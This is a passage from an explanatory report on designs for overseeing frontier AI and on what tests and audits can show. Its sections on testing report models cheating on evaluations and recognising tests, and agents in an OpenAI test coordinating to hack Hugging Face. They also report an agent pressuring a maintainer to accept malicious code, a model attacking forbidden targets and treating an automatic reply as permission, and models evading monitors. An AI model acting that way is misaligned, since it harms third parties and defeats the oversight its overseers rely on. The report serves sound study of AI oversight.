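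Thomas also concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same advantages by letting it collect industry fees, write rules faster and pay the roughly $1 million a year that a good AI engineer costs. He doubts that it would, because Congress has repeatedly combined these features in industry bodies but never in a direct regulator. His case for letting developers help write the rules therefore depends partly on what Congress is willing to pass. A government that could hire at market rates would have less need for their help.

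Nguyen and colleagues find the FINRA model reasonable but point out that an AI examiner's findings, unlike a stockbroker's records, might be military secrets. A body with early access to every leading model would also be an obvious target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work among separate institutions, with developers paying for shared testing tools but not for the standards. They would also have the body certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than one model on one day, because models change too quickly.

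The White House accord of September 2026 did not create an industry regulator or turn CAISI, the American testing center, into the supervisor that Thomas wants.

### A public examiner with private help

ARI would put a government regulator in charge from the start. Its blueprint covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would publish a safety framework for five kinds of risk:

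- Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.
- Offensive hacking.
- Automated AI research.
- Harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence campaigns.
- Autonomy, including loss of control.

The regulator would set a minimum standard for these frameworks, so Larkfield could not pass an audit by promising very little. It would revise the standard regularly but never weaken it. Examiners would check whether Larkfield's framework met the standard and whether the company followed its framework. One team would test the models, and another would continuously examine the company's practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest American banks.

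Government examiners would do all the work at first, and private verifiers would join later if enough good ones emerged. ARI expects the government to have enough expertise but not enough staff for every examination. Examining five kinds of risk at five developers every quarter would already require 100 examinations a year. In the later stage, the government and a verifier chosen by the developer would both examine each kind of risk. Eventually two verifiers might do so, with the government choosing one of them. The government would always carry out some examinations itself, and it alone would decide whether a framework was good enough.

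Only the government could punish a developer. In an emergency, senior officials could halt training or recall a model, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. If they asked, the order would stay in force during a fast-track review, and would lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. A mistaken order could therefore delay Larkfield for more than three days, but that seems tolerable when the alternative might be irreversible harm.

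The blueprint also requires quarterly reports on how much of a developer's AI research its models carry out without people, and another report within four business days of any major change. If AI speeds up its own development, a standard that the regulator revises every year or two could be out of date before it takes effect. With the reports, the regulator would at least have some warning. They would be confidential, though the public would get summaries of the part about safety.

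ARI's plan would require the most from the government, which would need skilled testers and experienced inspectors before any private market existed to help. CAISI's $10 million a year would cover little of this. ARI calls for dedicated funding and special hiring powers, perhaps those of a national laboratory. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Congress has not enacted anything like it. Jefferson Public Radio reported in October that the Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill, would write testing requirements into federal law.

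### The EU AI Office

The European Union already has a public body that can do much of this, the European Commission's AI Office. It enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. The strictest rules apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

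The Act leaves open how a developer should do all this, so a group of independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework, sends it to the AI Office and reports on each covered model before release. It must usually arrange tests by outside evaluators as well. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies.

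Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules through the AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict a model's sale or order its recall. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be about $600 million, 200 times the highest fine for a repeat violation in Illinois.

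The AI Office acts mainly as an orchestrator, supervising what developers write and do. It can also act as a trustee by testing a model itself if the developer's documents don't settle whether it complies, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk. A panel of scientists can alert the Office to such risks. But developers don't need its approval before releasing a model. If Larkfield's report looked convincing, its model could be on sale for months before the Office tried the long conversation that defeats the model's safeguards. If Larkfield had published the weights, a recall would have little practical effect because people could keep using their copies.

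Thomas notes that the European system also gives industry a part, since the Act leaves detailed technical standards to private bodies whose members come mostly from companies in the field. He takes this as evidence that even an ambitious public regulator ends up relying on the companies' expertise. The regulator does rely on it, but an overseer can take advice from developers without giving them votes on its board.

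### The four designs compared

The table shows what the body examines, who does the work and what power the body has in each of the four designs. These were the three questions behind the trustee and orchestrator models.

| Design | What is examined | Who does the work | What the public authority can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private verifiers | Models and practices, against outcomes set by the state or standards written by the verifier | Competing private organizations | License verifiers and revoke their licenses; California can't require developers to use one |
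| Industry body under a supervisor | Models before anyone deploys them, and practices throughout | The industry body's staff | Approve or replace rules, hear appeals, impose fines and suspend models |
| Public examiner | Models and practices, against a public minimum standard | Government staff, perhaps with private verifiers later | Penalize developers; halt or recall a model, subject to a court |
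| EU AI Office | Frameworks and reports first, and models where needed | Developers and outside evaluators, then the Office or its appointed experts | Demand information, impose fines, restrict or recall a model |

All four designs examine both models and practices, so the choice between testing and auditing largely disappears, but the designs still differ in their power over developers. A private verifier can withdraw its certificate, but that matters only if the law or the market makes the certificate valuable. The other three designs give a public authority direct power over the developer. The industry body uses this power earliest, because a model has to pass before anyone deploys it, while the AI Office may not step in until a model is already on sale.

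### Who answers when something goes wrong

Suppose a verifier certifies Larkfield's model and a customer then uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. Larkfield points to its certificate. The verifier says it applied the state's standard correctly, and the state agency says finding the flaw was the verifier's job. Each may be partly right. Critics of mixed systems worry about this kind of divided responsibility. It can also weaken oversight before any accident, because each checker may be less careful if it believes another will catch its mistakes.

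Ball's safe harbor would make the problem worse because the hospital could not recover its losses from Larkfield unless the company had been at least grossly negligent. The penalty he describes for a careless verifier is the loss of its license, which would not compensate the hospital.

Supporters of a mixed system can reply that the law should specify in advance who makes each judgment and who pays for a mistake. ARI does much of this. The regulator alone decides what counts as safe enough, and passing an examination never protects a developer from lawsuits. A verifier would also be liable for its own negligence once the government relied on its work. The hospital could then sue Larkfield, and perhaps the verifier too if it was negligent. If the standard was too weak, the regulator would have to explain that to Congress. California's signed law also leaves Larkfield open to a lawsuit, because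 an audit counts only as evidence.

ARI's plan has gaps here. It might limit verifiers' liability in the early years to attract firms, and it would let several agencies share the government's work. If one agency tested Larkfield's model and another inspected its offices, each could blame the other for missing the flaw. The EU divides oversight in a similar way. Its AI Office oversees general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise many of the products built on them. Giving one named official the final decision on each developer would help clarify who is responsible.

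A single overseer would not make responsibility clear either. If a trustee had tested and approved the model, Larkfield would have an even better excuse, because the government had judged it safe. Whether the hospital gets compensation depends more on the liability rules than on the number of overseers.

Overlapping checks can even help find mistakes. In the later stages of ARI's plan, two examiners assess the same risk at the same developer, and a marked difference between their findings triggers a review. One might report that Larkfield's safeguards hold while the other breaks them in a week. The regulator would learn something about both the model and the first examiner, provided neither examiner had seen the other's report beforehand.

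## What tests can and cannot establish about a model

All four combined designs include tests of the models, and someone has to interpret the results. A trustee depends most on that interpretation. If it approves Larkfield's product for passing a test, the result has to be good evidence of what millions of customers could do with the product. It is much easier to get good evidence that a product is dangerous than that it is safe.

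### Proving that a model can

Testers only need to see a model do something to prove that it can. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. In December 2026, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken in on all 12 attempts. The median attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168.

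Even this result holds only under certain conditions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the testers had disabled the model's safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. But the centre also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

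An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. That doesn't prove it can't break in, because it might succeed with better tools, more computing power or human guidance. On an earlier simulated network, AISI found that models completed more steps of a 32-step attack when testers let them process more text. AISI therefore treats its results as a minimum estimate of what models can do.

A capability test does not show whether a model will use its abilities. GPT-6.2 Astra can break into networks, so its safety depends on whether it refuses when a criminal asks it to, and on whether it ever breaks in unprompted. Testers can try only a sample of the situations in which it might break in.

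### What 300 clean attempts prove

Suppose the public body testing Larkfield's new model makes 300 attempts to get dangerous biology advice past the safeguards, and none succeeds. If *p* is again the independent chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model's safeguards failed on 1 percent of attempts, testers would have a 4.9 percent chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent attempts. A higher failure rate would make that chance even smaller. Testers who see no failures can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. More generally, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence after *n* attempts without a failure is about 3/*n*.

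A limit of 1 percent still allows up to about 10,000 failures in a million such attempts. The testers would need about three million attempts without a failure to bring the limit down to one in a million. Software can send that many short requests, but no public body could run three million long conversations and have biologists grade the answers.

Proving that a model has a capability takes far fewer attempts than ruling it out. By the same reasoning, 12 successes in 12 attempts imply that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy is above about 78 percent. A trustee could refuse a launch based on a dozen tests, but might need more than several hundred to justify approving one.

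The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that they resemble what attackers will do. Testers' attempts are often not independent. If Larkfield's 300 attempts were 30 rewordings of each of ten ideas, and rewordings of the same idea tend to succeed or fail together, the testers have only about ten independent attempts. If all ten are unsuccessful, the calculation only puts the model's failure rate below 26 percent.

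The second assumption fails because attackers learn. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the American testing center, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online. CAISI's staff first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After more work, they combined the flaws with another kind of attack and succeeded about half the time. A tester who had counted only the early attempts would have reported that the protections never failed.

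A "universal jailbreak" is a way around a model's safety rules that works for many different requests, and anyone who reads about one can use it. For these attacks, the time a skilled team needs to find one is more informative than the share of requests a model refuses. By December 2025, AISI's testers had found some way past every system they tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

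A trustee could set a standard that, for example, a team of five experts must fail to find a universal jailbreak in two weeks. This would measure the safeguards, but the result would also depend on the experts' skill, since a better team might find a jailbreak in a day.

### One model, three scores

Capability tests have a different problem when models cheat. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task can take a human before the model's success rate falls to 50%. In June 2026, it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup (METR, 2026). On one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

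The score depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given; far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

Each way of scoring cheating has a drawback. Counting it as failure, METR's usual practice, treats the model as unable to do a task it might have done honestly. Counting it as success treats cheating as skill at the task. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the second interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

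METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, relying on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had given it.

If a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the limit by the first method and above it by the other two. A trustee could choose a scoring method before the test and apply it to every developer. That would stop a developer from choosing whichever method gave the result it preferred, but it wouldn't make the estimate more accurate.

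The problem also occurs outside METR's tasks. AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating in its hacking exercises, and all five tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may also recognize that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. NPR reported that Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. In April 2026, AISI described how an AI agent inside an isolated test environment worked out which organization was running it, even though the institute had taken precautions to prevent this.

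Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is harmless if the model can recognize that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Suppose testers think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model would sabotage its developer's work if it could get away with it. Suppose also that a harmless model always passes their test. If a harmful model would pass 20 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is harmful to about 2 percent. But if a harmful model usually recognizes the test, and so passes 90 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9 percent.

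METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because a company that notices cheating would probably also notice something worse. If a later model showed much less bad behavior, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A trustee that only required fewer observed violations might therefore reward a developer whose model had become better at hiding them.

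In a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September, OpenAI cautioned that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Behavioral tests can still produce useful findings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. They seem to cheat to complete the immediate task, though this habit led to a serious attack in July 2026.

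### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to a research model the company never intended to release. Many agents ran at the same time, each working on one exercise. They were supposed to have no contact with one another or the internet, but they got around both restrictions.

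For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

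Of the 898 exercises, 198 seemed impossible because none of OpenAI's models had ever solved them, and these made up 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. The agents had found a shortcut to the correct answers but expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program never checked how answers were obtained, so the attack would not have improved the agents' scores.

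In late May, an OpenAI team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. The people who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant these findings were, and the tests resumed. The attack began on 11 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day.

METR's investigation had limits too. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, far more than they could read, and relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. They also didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report.

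### What a release test could have caught

A rule that applies before public release would not have covered this research model, because it was never going to be released. A rule requiring tests before internal use would have come closer, but the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The company or trustee running such a test would have needed to contain the model first.

A release test of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did produce a warning. Agents running on that model played a smaller part in the incident, and METR had published its findings about the model's cheating on 26 June, about two weeks before the attack. Someone reading them could have predicted that agents would look for shortcuts on impossible tasks. Predicting that hundreds of agents would organize themselves would have been much harder, because testing one agent at a time doesn't show what they do together.

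Testing the product that customers use might have been misleading. OpenAI later built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks the surrounding computer systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Suppose a model attacked those systems in 30 percent of internal runs and 0.3 percent of runs in the public product. A trustee that tested the public product 300 times would have a 41 percent chance of seeing no attacks.

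Better monitoring during the tests would probably have helped more than a release test. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the reasoning that models write down as they work, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. The company says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is weaker evidence than a successful alarm, because OpenAI was judging its own system after it knew what to look for. Still, the missing monitors and the ignored signs from May were faults in how the company worked, which an outsider would not have found by questioning a finished model.

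Public testers can make similar mistakes. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times in July 2026, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities and pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

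AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alarm and found no evidence of real harm. It admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It now requires testers to justify internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a test. A trustee with its own laboratory would need the same precautions.

### A public test that found something

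The incidents gave AISI something specific to test for. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether it would attack outsiders without permission. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) explains how AISI did this without endangering anyone. A supply-chain attack inserts malicious code into software that other people rely on.

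The researchers had an AI model write 100 scenarios in which an agent faces a difficult hacking exercise. The instructions named the permitted targets, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Another AI model simulated the websites and people the agent dealt with, so the agent's actions could not affect the real world. The researchers ran each scenario five times with OpenAI's cyber filters off.

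GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on a forbidden target in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The researchers tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios, so its zero is less certain. Some runs ended before the agent had finished what it was attempting, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

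Souly and colleagues then took the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most often during early testing and added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. With that sentence, the model took unauthorized actions against outsiders in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50. That is still too often to safely leave the model unsupervised with internet access.

In the same ten scenarios, the model asked for permission to do something specific in 82 percent of runs. It always received the same automatic reply, telling it to proceed using its best judgment, and in 44 percent of runs it treated this as approval. A developer could use details like these to train the model, for example, to stop when nobody has actually answered its question.

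The 29.2 percent figure doesn't predict how GPT-6 Astra will behave for customers. The researchers designed the scenarios to tempt the model, and OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked much of what it tried. Souly and colleagues also suspect that the model sometimes misbehaved because it had detected that the environment was simulated. The difference between the models is more informative than any one model's rate, although a newer model may also be better at detecting a simulation.

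OpenAI's own testing might not have shown this result. OpenAI reported that, in its alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be correct, because a model can improve on average and get worse in one kind of situation. An outside tester who chooses the situations can find the exception. The result is probably the best evidence so far for having a public body run its own tests.

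But AISI built this test after similar attacks had already happened. It acknowledges that a full assessment would also have to find kinds of failure that no earlier model had shown, which it calls "an urgent and open technical question".

### More access and more frequent tests

Supporters of the trustee model can reply that many of these failures happen because testers start too late and see too little. OpenAI's review after the attack supports them. It found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model. Outsiders with access to that run's records could have noticed the increase weeks before the attack.

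According to The Decoder, METR said after the incident that outside investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. With such access, a trustee could compare a model's behavior during tests with its behavior in actual use, which would help address evaluation awareness. The trustee could also repeat its tests whenever the product or known attack methods changed.

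How much this would help depends partly on whether models' written reasoning still reflects what they are doing. In the Hugging Face incident, agents wrote openly about the attack, and some noted that it was probably unauthorized. OpenAI has since found that models of Astra's class can evade the company's monitors when testers instruct them to.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, goes further, arguing that even full access to a model's weights and training logs doesn't restore oversight once the model adapts to being evaluated. He offers this as a hypothesis, and his comparison of six AI governance systems relies only on his own ratings. Monitoring results so far suggest that overseers can still learn a lot from access, but a trustee shouldn't assume that this will always be true.

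Frequent testing also uses up tests. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network on its first try. Now that a model succeeds every time, AISI can't use the network to measure how much better the next model is. It would need a harder network, which might take months to build.

Even with more data, the trustee would still have to judge how likely a catastrophe is. Nuclear engineers estimate the likelihood of an accident by listing the ways a reactor can fail, giving each step in a failure a probability and combining the probabilities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this works when engineers can specify and bound the failures in advance. Nobody can do that yet for a general-purpose model used in open-ended situations. A test can supply one number in the calculation, such as how long a safeguard holds out, but the trustee would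 have to estimate many of the others.

A trustee could allow for this when it uses its powers. If its testers get dangerous help from Larkfield's product, the trustee can block the launch until Larkfield fixes the problem. If they don't, it can approve the product for a few thousand vetted customers and keep attacking it for another month before allowing a wider release. A staged release would limit the damage from a flaw the testers missed, provided Larkfield kept the weights on its own servers.

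## Whether process audits change what firms do

An overseer who doubts what tests can prove may prefer audits, but an audit helps only if it changes how the company works. Larkfield's auditors found that its security team had skipped some weekly reviews of the people using the unfiltered model. Suppose the team completes all 52 reviews the following year, but spends only five minutes on each before signing a template. The next auditors would find a full set of notes and report that Larkfield had fixed the problem.

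Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors who can't inspect an activity directly inspect the system that is supposed to control it, and that organizations respond by making that system easy to inspect. Sometimes staff satisfy the auditors with paperwork while carrying on as before, and other times they spend their time on whatever leaves good evidence for the audit.

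Power described a tendency but did not measure how often it holds. Public rules have required factories, banks and aircraft makers to manage their own risks, and the results show how such rules can succeed or fail.

### Plans that reduced pollution

In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted management-based rules that required factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, some subject to these rules and some not. She compared changes in pollution, so plants that had always been dirtier than others did not distort the result.

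Plants under the planning rules cut their total releases of toxic chemicals by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by using less of a chemical. This is good evidence that requiring plants to plan can change how they operate.

The main weakness is that the plants reported their own releases to a public federal database, the Toxics Release Inventory. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which compares states that adopted such programs at different dates, also presents strong evidence that they can affect pollution. But it cautions that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Suppose a plant releases 100 tons of a chemical but reports only 80. A new program leads it to cut its releases to 90 tons, and stricter checks make it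 report all of them. Its reported releases then rise by 10 tons even though its actual releases fell by 10.

Planning probably worked partly because a plant that wastes less of a chemical saves money by buying less of it. But many AI safeguards, such as Larkfield's monitor for long conversations, don't pay for themselves.

### Banks that measured their own risk

Bank regulation is a closer match for AI safety frameworks because it let firms measure a danger and tied costly precautions to the measurement. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with their owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Capital is expensive, so banks usually want to hold less of it. Under the international agreement Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, a bank could use its own statistical models to estimate the chance that each borrower would default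 within a year, and a lower estimate reduced the capital it was required to hold.

German supervisors required a bank to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and they examined the model before approving it for a group of loans. The bank then had to validate the model every year and correct it if its estimates didn't match actual defaults.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, examined the results from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 had adopted the new approach. Because supervisors approved the models in stages, each of these banks had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its own risk estimates and others still under a simpler rule. The banks estimated risk for both kinds of loan, but only the estimates for the first kind affected how much capital they needed.

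| | Bank's estimate set the capital requirement | Loan still under the simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8 percent | 2.6 percent |
| Actual default rate, depending on the year | 2.1 to 3.0 percent | 1.9 to 2.6 percent |
| Average interest rate | 8.8 percent | 7.9 percent |

The loans the banks rated safer defaulted more often. The banks also charged more for them, which suggests they knew about the risk.

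The two groups of borrowers might have differed in some other way, so Behn and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from at least two banks. A toolmaker, for example, might have one loan from a bank whose model has approval and another from a bank still waiting for it. Both banks estimate the toolmaker's chance of default in the coming year. For companies like this, the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 percent lower than those that did not.

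Banks' estimates of default rates were least accurate where a low estimate saved the most capital. For the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, the average estimate was 0.06 percent, but the actual default rate was 0.53 percent. Banks with less capital to spare gave lower estimates for the same borrower in the same year. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement on the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent.

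Supervisors missed this for several reasons. They examined hundreds of models one at a time, and too few loans under any one model defaulted to prove a bias quickly. They also didn't see the interest rates on individual loans. Finally, the bias came mainly from new loans, because the banks left their estimates for existing loans alone when a model was approved. A sudden drop in those estimates would have attracted attention.

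Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud. Some of the bias could have come from competition, because a bank whose model is too optimistic about a borrower will tend to win that borrower's business. But this explanation doesn't fit the higher interest rates well, and either way the banks held too little capital for the risks they took. The approved models were better than the others at telling risky borrowers from safe ones, so a supervisor who checked only whether a model ranked borrowers correctly would have rated them highly despite the bias.

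AI developers have a similar incentive when their own test results decide which safeguards they need. Suppose Larkfield must add expensive safeguards if its model answers at least 60 of 100 dangerous biology questions correctly. The graders count 64 correct answers. Staff then recheck the borderline ones and decide that six are too vague to help anyone, which lowers the score to 58. Each decision is defensible, and an auditor would find that Larkfield followed its approved method.

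A bias would be harder to prove at Larkfield than at the banks. Behn and colleagues had almost 238,000 observations of loans under the new approach, and some borrowers defaulted every year. An AI overseer has only a handful of developers to study, a few models from each and, hopefully, no catastrophes.

### Boeing's certifiers

Unlike banks, aircraft makers also had their own employees do some of the regulator's checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers appoint staff to check on its behalf whether a design meets its rules. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

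The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated how the Boeing 737 MAX had gained approval and published its final report in September 2020. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS flight-control software activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the test, but the committee found that they had not reported it to the agency.

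These employees depended on Boeing for their pay and careers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the 737 MAX had complied with the rules. The House committee that investigated the aircraft's two crashes treated that as evidence that the rules were inadequate. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that gave the FAA more control over whom manufacturers could appoint to do certification work on the agency's behalf and prohibited managers from interfering with them.

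The aircraft case shows how a process can break down when the people who find a problem answer to the company that wants approval. More paperwork would not have helped much, because somebody had already found the danger and the regulator needed to hear about it. But one aircraft doesn't prove that delegation usually fails, and flying became much safer during decades when manufacturers did much of the certification work.

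### What developers have committed themselves to

An audit of an AI developer starts with the developer's own rules, and most of these give an auditor little to check. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from a risk-management scheme that adapts practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company finds risks, decides which are acceptable and reduces them, and who makes and checks the decisions. Scores on each criterion could range from zero, for no mention, to 100 percent, for an exemplary commitment.

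The median company scored 18 percent overall. The table shows the five companies that Stelling and colleagues count as frontier developers. It also includes Microsoft, which scored highest for internal audit, and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which scored highest for external audit.

| Company | Overall | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 75% |
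| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 50% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 10% |

Seven of the twelve firms scored zero on internal audit, meaning their frameworks gave it no role in managing AI risk. Several of them are large listed companies that surely have internal auditors for their accounts, so a zero means only that the framework doesn't mention using internal auditors for AI safety.

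Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written frameworks, not their conduct, so a score could depend more on the length of a company's document than on how careful the company was. They also helped set the standard they applied, since they work at SaferAI, a nonprofit whose researchers helped write the underlying scheme. They disclose that SaferAI also advised G42 on its framework. Other graders have ranked the companies differently. But the scores come with quotations and reasons, so readers can check them, and the wording of a framework matters a great deal to an auditor.

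No company set a clear numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed. Under Google DeepMind's framework, safety arguments "may be updated if deemed necessary" after a model's release. If the company doesn't update them, an auditor can confirm only that it didn't consider an update necessary. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Reviewers could therefore confirm that the right people had signed a safety report without checking whether the report was correct.

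None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic, G42, Microsoft and xAI made fairly strong commitments to protect employees who report problems, but most of the others scored 10 percent or less on this. Those low scores may be one of the more worrying results, given what happened at Boeing.

### A policy the company can rewrite

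Developers can also change their rules between audits. In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI promised that outside experts would test its safeguards. The final version, published in August, omitted both that promise and the draft's capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded those thresholds in tests of hacking ability. Google DeepMind's framework once gave AI progress at twice its 2020–2024 pace as an example of a dangerous acceleration, but the next version referred only to "historical rates".

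These companies gave no clear reasons for the changes. Anthropic did explain its reasons for a much bigger change. On 24 February 2026, version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, dropped a commitment to pause training. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy included this commitment and set capability levels with required safeguards for each. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original wording required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

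The main reason was competition. The argument was that if Anthropic stopped while its rivals continued, the dangerous models would arrive anyway and a relatively careful developer would have less influence over them. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic (2026) also said that two years of experience had shown it the policy's shortcomings as well as its benefits, and promised new measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

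Stelling and colleagues mention another argument for flexibility, which is that rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk. If a team knows that a high score would halt the company's most important project, it has a reason not to find one, much as the German banks had a reason to judge borrowers safe.

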